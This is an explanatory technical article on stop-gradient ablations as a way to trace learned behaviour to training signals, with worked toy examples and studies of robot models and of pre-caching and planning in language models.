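# Stop-gradient ablations: tracing learned behavior to the training signal that produced it

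## What a stop-gradient ablation is

A stop-gradient ablation is an experiment on how a neural network learned its behavior. The experimenter trains the same network twice, from the same starting point and on the same data. One run is ordinary. In the other, the experimenter blocks one training signal from reaching some of the network's weights but keeps every step from input to output. If a behavior appears only in the ordinary run, the blocked signal probably helped produce it.

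The experiment is useful because networks rarely learn from only one signal. A robot model may learn to describe a scene and to move an arm. A game-playing agent may learn to predict its next image, the next reward and the value of a move. In each case, all the signals adjust the same weights, and nobody can tell from the finished weights which signal caused which adjustment.

### How a network learns

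A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In the forward pass, a computer runs an input through the formula layer by layer to get an output. The intermediate values are called activations. A loss function turns the output into one number that measures the error. If the loss is half the squared error, an output of 4 when the right answer is 6 gives a loss of ½(4−6)² = 2. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over many examples.

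The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its derivative. The derivatives are difficult to get for weights deep inside the formula. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation, the procedure that networks still use to compute them, which applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the loss.

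The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates backpropagation with a two-step chain, z = 3x + 1 followed by L = z². With x = 1, the forward pass gives z = 4 and L = 16. The backward pass starts at the loss, L. L changes by 2z = 8 per unit of z, and z changes by 3 per unit of x, so L changes by 8 × 3 = 24 per unit of x. A large network repeats this multiplication through all its layers. One backward pass gives the exact derivative for every weight and takes a small multiple of the forward pass's computation, whether the model has two weights or a billion, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Automatic Differentiation* points out.

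When a value feeds several later computations, backpropagation adds up the gradients from each of them. The gradient for a weight near the input is therefore a sum with one term for each gradient path, which is a chain of operations that carries the error signal from a loss back to that weight. A stop-gradient ablation removes chosen terms from this sum.

### Trunks, heads and tied weights

Networks with several losses usually have a shared trunk, also called a backbone, which is the set of layers that several outputs use. The heads are small modules on top of the trunk that each turn its activations into one kind of output. One loss normally trains the network for its main task. Designers sometimes add an auxiliary loss, usually to shape the trunk's internal representations. For example, they might train a robot model to also predict where its gripper will next touch something.

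A network can also use the same weights at several places in one computation, which is called weight tying. Rumelhart and colleagues handled tied weights in networks that run for several time steps by treating each step as a layer, averaging the gradient over all the copies of a weight, and changing every copy by the same amount. Current language models apply the same weights at every token position (a token is a word or a piece of one), so training that changes them at one position changes them at all positions. This makes it harder to cut a gradient path. Even under myopic training, where no gradient flows from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier ones, each position's loss still adjusts the weights that every position uses.

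### The operation

The stop-gradient operator, written sg(x) and also known as detach, has a two-part definition:

- going forward, sg(x) = x;
- going backward, the derivative of sg(x) with respect to x is 0.

The documentation of JAX, a numerical library for machine learning, illustrates the stop-gradient operator with the square of 3. The result is 9 with or without the operator, but the derivative is 6 without it and 0 with it, because the software treats the 3 as a constant. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along a path, so everything upstream of the operator gets zero gradient along that path.

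Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put the same idea in a more general form. They attach a number α to each connection in the computation and write the derivative of the loss L at a node n as

∂L/∂n = Σ α · (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂n),

where the sum runs over the nodes u that n feeds into. Ordinary backpropagation has α = 1 everywhere. A stop-gradient sets one α to 0. The α's appear only in the backward pass, so two networks with equal weights and different α's give the same output for every input. They drift apart only as training moves their weights differently.

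In code, the whole ablation is one changed line:

```
h      = trunk(x)
loss_A = A(head_A(h))
loss_B = B(head_B(stop_gradient(h)))    # ordinary run: B(head_B(h))
step all weights against the gradient of (loss_A + loss_B)
```

Head B still receives the true value of h and still learns from loss B, but loss B no longer changes the trunk. If the operator were in the first line, around `trunk(x)`, loss A would no longer change the trunk either.

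A head behind a stop-gradient reads the trunk without changing it, so researchers also use such heads to measure what the trunk encodes. A linear probe, for example, is a linear model fit to a network's activations to test whether they encode a given quantity, such as the position of an object. Cloud and colleagues applied the same principle with somewhat larger decoders. They trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, steering the digits 0–4 into one half and 5–9 into the other. They also trained separate decoders to rebuild every digit from one half alone, and kept the decoders' updates from affecting the encoding. The decoder on the second half could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for anything from 0 to 4. Without the stop-gradient, training the decoders could have added the missing information to the half being tested.

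### One weight and two losses

The smallest example that shows a cut's effect has one trunk weight, w, and two losses. Loss A is ½(w−2)². Loss B is ½(vw−6)², where v is the single weight of a head that takes w as input.

With v fixed at 1 for now, the derivative of A with respect to w is w−2, and that of B is w−6. Joint training converges to w = 4, where the two derivatives cancel. Each loss is then 2, for a total of 4. If we detach B from w, B becomes ½(v·sg(w)−6)². Only A's derivative then reaches w, which settles at 2. Loss A drops to 0 and loss B rises to ½(2−6)² = 8, so the total doubles to 8.

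When v trains as well, detaching doesn't change the derivative of B with respect to v, which is w(vw−6), because v is on the head's side of the cut. Both schemes now end at w = 2 and v = 3 with zero loss, so the final values don't show which scheme was used, even though the two take different paths. From w = 1 and v = 1, with a step size of 0.1, the first joint step takes w to 1.6 and the first detached step takes it only to 1.1.

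So the same cut raises the loss by 4 units in one setting and not at all in the other. The ablation tests whether the trunk had to change for B, given everything the head could do by itself. A null result can occur even when B sends a large gradient into the trunk, as in the second setting, where the network did just as well without that gradient.

The detached run also no longer descends the total loss. At w = 2 with v held at 1, raising w would reduce the total, but the update does not account for this. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, call such an update a semi-gradient and note that it may not be the gradient of any objective. Once v trains, this is true of the toy case. In a true gradient, the derivative of the w-component with respect to v equals the derivative of the v-component with respect to w, but here the first is 0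 and the second is 2vw−6. In bad cases, semi-gradient updates can cycle forever. A plain cut between a trunk and one of its heads is better behaved, since the trunk minimizes loss A by itself and head B adapts to the resulting trunk.

### Why most stop-gradients are there

Engineers add most stop-gradients in working code to keep training stable or to make a loss compute the intended update, not to run experiments. *CogniEdit* (2025), a method for training image editors, applies them to target values and baseline estimates for stability. The documentation for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, recommends one inside the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The code subtracts the largest score to avoid numerical overflow, and no gradient should flow through that subtraction. Some self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled data, also rely on a stop-gradient.

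Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, shows what goes wrong without a stop-gradient. An agent estimates the value of a state, then moves, collects a reward and estimates the value of the next state. The reward plus the second estimate is the target for the first. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* tutorial works through one step with three weights. With a stop-gradient on the target, the update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). When the gradient flows through the target, the update is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), so the first weight moves the opposite way. This second update also lowers the estimated value of the next state, so the target and the first estimate are pulled toward each other.

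In a stop-gradient ablation, the experimenter blocks a gradient path that ordinary training leaves open, to see what the network then fails to learn. Whether blocking the path improves training is a secondary question, though robotics papers often investigate both questions.

### Four operations that are easy to confuse with it

The toy network shows how a stop-gradient differs from similar interventions. In the table, both weights are trainable unless otherwise noted, and both start at 1.

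| Intervention | w | v | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (joint training) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient between loss B and w | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete loss B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Freeze w | 1 | 6 | ½ | 0 |
| Feed head B a zero instead of w, throughout training | 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Feed head B a zero instead of w, after joint training | 2 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Deleting a loss removes its effect on the trunk but also stops its head from learning, so v keeps its initial values. A stop-gradient ablation can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from deletion. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. To some versions they added a head that predicts where the gripper will next make contact. The model succeeded in 93.1% of trials without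 the head and in 85.5% when the head's loss could alter the trunk. With the head behind a stop-gradient, and its features passed to the module that produces actions, success rose to 96.2%. The prediction task was useful and its gradient did the damage, though the first two results alone would suggest that the task itself was harmful. An and colleagues ran one random seed per version and took the 85.5% from a preliminary configuration, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but differences in seed and configuration seem unlikely to explain all 10.7 points.

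*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) varied both operations in one experiment. It trained four versions of a two-armed robot model, with or without a stop-gradient between the action loss and the backbone, and with or without a separate loss for predicting the next subtask in words. Over 150 trials each, the success rate was 17.3% with neither, 26.0% with only the stop-gradient, 24.7% with only the subtask loss, and 28.0% with both. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the extra gain from combining them is too small to distinguish from noise. Deleting a loss often has side effects, and here the model without the subtask loss acted on the instruction for the whole task instead of the current subtask.

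*Training a subset of parameters*, a documentation page for the neural-network library Haiku, defines freezing as holding some parameters fixed while updating others. A frozen trunk doesn't learn from any loss, whereas a detached trunk still learns from every loss except one. In the toy network, freezing w keeps loss A at ½, which no stop-gradient on B would do.

Removing a forward connection eliminates both the information and the gradient that pass through it. The head no longer receives input from the trunk, so if the head performs worse, the experimenter cannot tell whether the missing information or the missing gradient is responsible.

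In *Action Shaping*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared close relatives of these interventions. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated bodies to move, with a network whose shared trunk feeds a base head that chooses an action and a second head that adds a correction to it. In ordinary training, the correction grows and then shrinks as the base head takes over its role, after which the second head can be removed with almost no loss in performance. Across six tasks and two learning algorithms, they measured the correction's final size as a fraction of its peak. This was 0.10 after ordinary training and nearly the same, 0.06, when they detached the second head from the trunk. It was much higher when they gave the second head its own trunk (0.55 under one algorithm and 0.68 under the other) and when they froze the trunk and base head (0.68 and 0.77). The gradient from the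 second head into the trunk was therefore unnecessary for the correction to shrink. An experimenter who had tried to block that gradient by separating the trunks, or by freezing the trunk and base head, would have wrongly concluded that it was necessary.

The last related method, ablating activations, involves no training. Researchers overwrite part of a finished model's internal activity and see how its behavior changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two common versions: setting a component's output to zero, or replacing it with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to create activity the model never normally has. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a language model and are unrelated to the output heads above. In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed the 144 attention heads of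 the language model BERT one at a time and found that most mattered little. The method needs care even when the question is only about the finished model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) calls for a check on exactly what the code sets to zero, a score that has room to rise or fall, and matched controls on data not used to choose the heads.

Ablating activations tests what a feature does in the finished model, but not why training produced it, and the two can differ. In one of An and colleagues' versions, the connection from the contact head to the action module started at zero and hardly grew. Setting the head's contribution to zero after training changed success on the benchmark's goal-directed tasks from 94.8% to 95.6%, a difference within noise. Yet a model trained without any contact head succeeded on only 90.6% of those tasks. An and colleagues conclude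 that the head's presence altered the course of training but that the head played no part in the finished policy. The evidence that the head helped training is thin, since it comes from one seed and the average over all task groups rose by just 0.7 points. In preliminary experiments where the connection started at random values, zeroing the head's contribution cut success on the goal-directed tasks by 28 points.

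## Do language models prepare for later tokens?

At every position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for each token that could come next, and training scores the prediction at each position separately. Yet the activations at a position also carry information about tokens beyond the next one.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, found that a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, encodes information about later tokens. A hidden state is the list of activations at one position after one layer. They inserted one into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, which they had optimized to bring out this information. For example, they might take the state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", supply "New" as the next token, and check whether the model continued with "York". At some layers, the model's continuation matched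 that of the original run more than 48% of the time. A bigram model, which guesses each token from only the one before it, matched it 20.1% of the time. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably easier to predict than average.

The effect doesn't reach far in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict tokens at increasing distances. Accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from token frequencies alone.

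### Two explanations

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how training could produce such information when each prediction counts only toward its own loss. They proposed two explanations:

- **Pre-caching.** The model computes a feature now because gradients from later positions rewarded it, even if the feature is useless for the current prediction.
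- **Breadcrumbs.** The model computes a feature because it helps with the current prediction, and the feature happens to help later predictions too.

A feature that encodes the topic of a paragraph could easily be a breadcrumb, since the topic helps predict almost every word. A partial result in a long multiplication is a better candidate for pre-caching if the model computes it before the answer begins. Breadcrumbs and pre-caching differ only in which loss trained the feature, although Wu and colleagues sometimes describe pre-caching as deliberate.

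A stop-gradient ablation can, in principle, distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes features because they will help with later tokens, from breadcrumbs, where features that help predict the current token also happen to help with later ones. If no gradient flows from later losses into earlier activations, training doesn't reward a feature for being useful later, so any remaining benefit from earlier activations must come from breadcrumbs. A probe can't distinguish the two because it finds the same information either way.

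Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already tried this ablation informally. They trained four ordinary and four myopic language models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, tuning the training settings separately for each architecture. The myopic models did almost as well as the ordinary ones at the smallest size but fell further behind as the models got larger. The researchers published no numbers and warned against treating the result as strong evidence.

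### The gradient as a sum over pairs of positions

To see where a language model's gradient comes from, suppose for a moment that position i has its own copy, θᵢ, of the shared weights θ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient for the shared weights is then the sum

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

Each term describes how the weights, as used at position i, affect the prediction at position j. Terms with j < i are zero because the model's predictions never depend on later tokens. A text with three positions has six other terms:

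| | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **θ₁** | present | future | future |
| **θ₂** | 0 | present | future |
| **θ₃** | 0 | 0 | present |

The "present" terms on the diagonal train each position to make its own prediction. The "future" terms off the diagonal train it to produce activations that help later positions, so these terms can cause pre-caching. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Wu and colleagues call gradient descent "myopic descent" when all the off-diagonal terms are removed.

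### Myopic attention

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention is the only route by which one position can affect another. An ordinary attention head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies each position's hidden state h by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q, a key k and a value v.
2. At position i, it compares the query with the keys of all positions up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1.
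3. It outputs the average of the values under those weights.

Wu and colleagues changed only the keys and values that come from earlier positions. For each earlier position j, the head computes them from a detached copy of the hidden state:

k̃ⱼ = W_K · sg(hⱼ) and ṽⱼ = W_V · sg(hⱼ).

Position i's own key and value still come from the ordinary hidden state. The output at position i is

[exp(qᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σⱼ<ᵢ exp(qᵢ·k̃ⱼ) ṽⱼ] / Zᵢ,

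where Zᵢ is the sum of all the exponentials. Since k̃ⱼ and kⱼ are the same numbers, the forward pass doesn't change.

The gradient from the loss at position i passes through k̃ⱼ and ṽⱼ to W_K and W_V, then stops at the detached copy of hⱼ. The loss can therefore still train the model to read earlier hidden states, but it can't change those states to make them more useful to position i. Wu and colleagues count the key and value weights as part of the position that does the reading. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, instead cut the gradient one step closer to the loss, after the past keys and values are computed.

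The same mechanism can also replace the past keys and values with those of a separate, frozen model, which gives what Wu and colleagues call a local myopic model. Replacing them with zeros gives a "transformer bigram" model, which receives no information from earlier tokens.

### What counts as a myopic model

It would be natural to define a myopic model as one that minimizes the loss at each position. With shared weights, however, this doesn't work. Changing the weights to improve the prediction at position i also changes what the model computed at earlier positions, so the definition would allow pre-caching back in. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the weights that produce the past from those that make the present prediction. They write ℓᵢ(θ̃,…,θ̃,θ) for the loss at position i when all earlier positions use weights θ̃ and position i uses θ. The model with weights θ̃ is tied-myopic if

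θ̃ minimizes Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃,…,θ̃,θ) over all choices of θ.

In other words, given the past that the model itself produces, no other weights would make better present predictions.

The myopia gap is the lowest total loss that any myopic model can reach minus the lowest that any model can reach. It is a property of an architecture and a dataset, not of one trained model. For a particular model with weights θ*, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

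max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*,…,θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*,…,θ*,θ)].

This is how much present predictions could improve if the past stayed the same and the present weights no longer had to serve later positions.

A case with one weight shows how these quantities differ. Let x be the weight as past positions use it and y the same weight as the present position uses it, with total loss

f(x,y) = ½(y−1)² + ½(x+y)².

Tying the weights makes x equal y. Myopic descent follows only the derivative with respect to y, which is (y−1) + (x+y). With x = y this becomes 3y−1, so the weight settles at 1/3, where the loss is 0.444. Full descent also accounts for the effect of x. It minimizes ½(y−1)² + 2y² and settles at 1/5, where the loss is 0.400, so the myopia gap is 0.044. If we hold the past (x) at 1/5 and vary only y, the best y is 2/5 and the loss falls to 0.360, so the local myopia bonus of the fully trained model is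 0.040.

Myopic descent is a semi-gradient method, like the detached updates in the one-weight network earlier. If it starts from the best weight, 1/5, it moves to 1/3 and the total loss rises. Wu and colleagues prove that it still converges to a myopic solution, with a suitable step size, if f meets three conditions. First, f must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Second, its gradient must not change too abruptly. Third, f must be forward-biased, which means roughly that the present derivative changes more with the present weights than with the past ones. Formally, the sum of the matrix of second derivatives in y and the matrix of mixed derivatives in x and y must be positive definite with a bounded condition number. In the example above, these are 2 and 1, so their sum is positive.

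Without forward bias, myopic descent can fail even on a convex loss. One example is f(x,y) = ½(y−2x−1)² + ½x², whose second derivative in y is 1 and mixed derivative is −2, giving a negative sum. With tied weights (x = y), myopic descent follows the derivative −(y+1). Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.1, then 0.21, and grows without bound, although the total loss is lowest at −½.

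Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers, because the past affects a prediction only through attention while the present weights affect it through every layer. But a real transformer's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a myopic GPT-2 is close to the best myopic model.

### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first tested the method where they knew what pre-caching would look like. At each of 64 positions, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ from a normal distribution and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When the switch is 0, the correct output is just xₙ. When it is 1, the correct output is

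sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The sine of a position's own number is never useful at that position, but it might be useful at any of the next ten. A model that pre-caches can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up the last ten in its second. Without pre-caching, it has to gather ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size. Weight tying doesn't remove this difficulty, because no position uses its own sine.

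They trained ordinary and myopic versions of a two-layer transformer on 30 million sequences for each of four values of p. The losses below are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models almost solved the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than outputting zero. The ordinary model learned to pre-cache even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine.

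The results from linear probes matched the pre-caching strategy. In the ordinary models, the input to the first layer correlated only with xₙ. After the first layer, a probe could recover sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it could recover the earlier ones as well, and a single direction in the activations appeared to hold their sum. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because a linear probe can only rescale and add its inputs, and the correlation between x and sin(10x) is less than 10⁻²⁰ for normally distributed x. In the myopic models, the activations looked more like a crude computation of all ten sines at once.

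This ablation is about as clean as the method allows, because blocking the gradient removes the behavior, the probes locate it in the ordinary model, and the task rules out any other incentive to learn it. But Wu and colleagues designed the task so that a small model could hardly succeed in another way. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, and provides little evidence about how often it does so on text.

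### Multiplication and filler tokens

Multiplication is closer to what people ask language models to do. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and padded every number with zeros to the same length. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

Both models were nearly perfect when one of the numbers had three digits or fewer, and both scored close to zero on products of two eight-digit numbers. They differed on problems of intermediate difficulty, such as products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, where the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Average accuracy across all problems would have hidden much of this gap, because cutting the gradient made no difference on problems that were very easy or far too hard.

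The padding allowed a more specific test because a padding zero is trivial to predict, so the loss at that position does little to train difficult computation there. Gradients from the answer could still train the model to use the extra positions for intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to a length of either five or ten. On products of two five-digit numbers, the longer padding raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 99% but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%.

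The ordinary model's improvement fits pre-caching well. The myopic model's decline needs another explanation, because unused padding should be harmless in itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, which may account for some of the difference between the two models at the longer length. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a related ability in far larger models, whose intermediate reasoning steps can be decoded from their hidden states at meaningless filler tokens such as dots.

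### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text and search queries. They cut every passage to 64 tokens. The loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

| Model | Source of the past keys and values | Loss |
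|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own hidden states | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own hidden states, detached | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | A frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | Zeros | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. The ordinary model improves on the bigram model by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that improvement, or 94%. So most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier tokens doesn't depend on gradients flowing from later losses into earlier activations. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the use of context at this scale.

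However, the bigram model is a low bar, and a gap of 0.12 isn't trivial for a language model. It means the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability on (geometric) average. For comparison, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reports that increasing the size of ordinary transformers trained on educational web text from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered their loss by 0.21. The data and text lengths were different, so the comparison is rough, but the myopia gap looks more than half as large as the improvement from almost tripling the model's size.

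The loss at each position helps show where the gap comes from. Wu and colleagues measured it on PG-19, a collection of books, where the average loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic model did better at the first few positions, where there are few earlier tokens to use and all its computation goes into predicting the next token. It quickly fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew. We would expect this pattern if there were a trade-off between present and future predictions, but not if the myopic model were simply worse at everything.

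A small gap means that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but the ordinary model may still pre-cache. There may be two good solutions, one with pre-caching and one without, and ordinary training could find the first. Wu and colleagues make a similar point by splitting the gap into the improvement in present predictions when a model ignores the future and the resulting decline in later predictions. Both could be large and nearly cancel.

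They used the local myopic model to check whether the ordinary model gives up present accuracy for the sake of later tokens. The local myopic model learned to make present predictions from the frozen ordinary model's hidden states, and improved the loss by only 0.02. They read this as a sign that the ordinary model gives up little. The true local bonus could be somewhat larger, because it is defined using the best possible weights, which a training run may not find.

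Even if 0.02 is accurate, a low local myopia bonus is weak evidence against pre-caching. The bonus measures how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction, which can be very little when a network has spare capacity. In the sine task, the ordinary model depends heavily on pre-caching, but at p = 0.3 its loss divided by p was 0.0030. Loss can't go below zero, so the bonus on the same scale can be at most 0.0030.

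### Larger models

To test whether the gap in loss changes with model size, Wu and colleagues used eight models from Pythia, a family of public language models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one further, once with ordinary descent and once with myopic descent. All runs used the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed text collection. The gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

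Part of the gap may come from undoing what the models had already learned. Ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from a checkpoint produced by ordinary training. Such a checkpoint may already contain pre-cached features and later layers that rely on them. Myopic training does not reward keeping these features, and changes to the shared weights can damage them. This effect could well be larger for larger models.

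The measured gap could also be too small, because a stop-gradient doesn't delete a feature that is already there. If some pre-cached features survived the extra training, the myopic models kept a benefit that they could not have learned by themselves. The training settings were the same for both runs at each size but differed between sizes. The largest model took eight times as many steps as the smallest, at one-fifth of the learning rate, so some of the trend might reflect how far each model could move from its checkpoint.

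The Conjecture models showed the same trend. They appear to have been myopic from the start of training, which would avoid the checkpoint problem, so the agreement adds some support despite the missing numbers. I would want the Pythia comparison repeated from scratch at three or four sizes before relying on the shape of the curve. The gap also depends on more than size. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on simple children's stories and got a myopic loss of 3.29 and an ordinary loss of 2.53. That gap is far larger than GPT-2's, though their gradient cut was also stricter.

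Wu and colleagues also compared the two parts of the gradient at public training checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The present part was consistently larger than the future part, and they infer that the immediate prediction dominates training. But the size of a gradient is a poor guide to which learned behavior depends on it. In the one-weight network earlier, cutting a large gradient did no lasting harm once the head could adapt. A small gradient that always points the same way can also build up a feature over many steps.

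### From pre-caching to planning

Wu and colleagues suggest that their larger models are "planning for the future" in a way that small models can't. Pre-caching is weaker than planning in the usual sense, because a model can compute a sine for possible later use without representing any particular later output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard: an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and must also shape the text leading up to it. For instance, a representation of "accountant" should cause the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it.

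Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the ability to prepare for later tokens increased with scale. On rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the end of the previous line in three model families. When they replaced activations to test whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B's output depended on it at that position.

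*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. It finds that adding a steering vector to the activations at the end of a line changes both the rhyme and the words before it across many models. The two results may be compatible, because steering shows that a model can respond to a signal about the rhyme, while replacing activations tests whether it normally uses the signal already there.

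All of these experiments intervene on trained models, so they can't show which loss produced the representations. A model could learn to plan even under myopic training. If representing a later word helps predict the next token, as with "an" before "accountant", the loss at the current position rewards it directly.

### Longer texts

The experiments on ordinary text used sequences of only 64 tokens, so there was little room for information to become useful much later. The losses at each position make a larger gap plausible on longer texts, but they can't show whether the gap would keep growing or level off.

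Monea and colleagues worked with texts of 4,096 tokens, but changed the architecture instead of cutting a gradient. They started from the same split between present and future terms and asked whether the two compete when they train the same hidden state. Their model inserts a special token after every input token and makes predictions only at the special tokens. Later positions can attend to all earlier input tokens, but only to special tokens within a window of 64 positions. The hidden states at input tokens are therefore free to serve later predictions, while those at special tokens mostly serve the present one.

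This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion. Monea and colleagues take this growth as a sign that separation will help more at larger scales. But the special tokens also give the model more computation. A control model had the same extra computation but used one set of hidden states for both jobs. The separated model's loss was lower than the control's by 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes. The benefit of separation itself is therefore small and roughly constant, and nearly all the growth comes from the extra computation. The main results come from one run per size, although three runs at 131 million parameters confirmed that the advantage over the control was larger than chance would explain.

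The result makes it likely that ordinary models do some work for later tokens that makes them worse at predicting the current one, and that this raises their loss by around 0.02. The increase is close to the local myopia bonus that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, but the set-ups differ so much that the match is only suggestive. The result is also consistent with a myopia gap that grows with model size, because larger models may depend more on pre-caching without a larger increase in loss.

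## Three gradient routes to a feature in a next-token predictor

The myopia gap describes a whole model, so it doesn't reveal which features the gradients from later losses produced. Rofin and colleagues trace individual features to their training signals, especially features that seem useless for predicting the next token. For example, a transformer trained on the board game Othello tracks pieces that don't affect which moves are legal next.

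Pre-caching could explain this, since a piece that doesn't matter now may matter a few moves later. Rofin and colleagues add another explanation, circuit sharing. The model uses the same weights at every token position, so a feature that training rewards at one position also appears at others where it is useless.

A feature here is any quantity that a linear probe could read from a hidden state, that is, a weighted sum w·hᵢ of the activations in hᵢ, the hidden state at position i after some layer. The feature is useless at that position if at least one optimal next-token predictor doesn't compute it there. This definition depends only on the task, so a particular network might still use a "useless" feature as a convenient step toward its next prediction.

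### Splitting the gradient at one hidden state

To split the gradient, choose one hidden state hᵢ and compute the gradients twice, once normally and once with hᵢ detached. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let ℓ̃ⱼ be the same loss with hᵢ detached. The two losses have the same value, but their gradients differ by whatever flows from position j back through hᵢ. This gives three parts:

| Part | Formula | Gradient paths |
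|---|---|---|
| Direct | ∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓ̃ᵢ | From the prediction at position i, through hᵢ |
| Pre-cached | Σⱼ>ᵢ (∇ℓⱼ − ∇ℓ̃ⱼ) | From later predictions, through hᵢ |
| Shared | Σⱼ ∇ℓ̃ⱼ | From any prediction, avoiding hᵢ |

When we add the three parts, the detached terms for position i and all later positions cancel. Positions before i don't depend on hᵢ, so detaching it doesn't change their gradients. The total is therefore the ordinary gradient, Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ, and the split is exact at every step of training.

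A model with one weight, θ, and two positions shows how this works. Let h₁ = θ and h₂ = 2θ. Position 1 outputs h₁ and should output 3. Position 2 reads both hidden states, outputs h₁ + h₂ and should output 7. Each loss is half the squared error. At θ = 1 the outputs are 1 and 3, so the errors are −2 and −4. The gradient of ℓ₁ is −2 × 1 = −2, and the gradient of ℓ₂ is −4 × (1 + 2) = −12. With h₁ detached, these become 0 and −4 × 2 = −8. The parts for h₁ are then:

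- direct: −2 − 0 = −2
- pre-cached: −12 − (−8) = −4
- shared: 0 + (−8) = −8

The three parts add up to −14, the full gradient. All three push θ up, and h₁ rises with it. If the output at position 1 had already been correct, the direct part would have been zero, but the other two would still have changed h₁. A feature can therefore develop at a position where it doesn't improve that position's own output.

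The shared part is a remainder, so it can include pre-caching at other positions. Suppose each position in a 60-token text computes a feature only for later positions to use, so that all of the computation is pre-caching. For any one position, the pre-cached part includes only later uses of that position's own copy of the feature, and gradients that flow through the other 59 copies count as shared. A large shared part therefore doesn't prove that the feature helped with an immediate prediction at another position.

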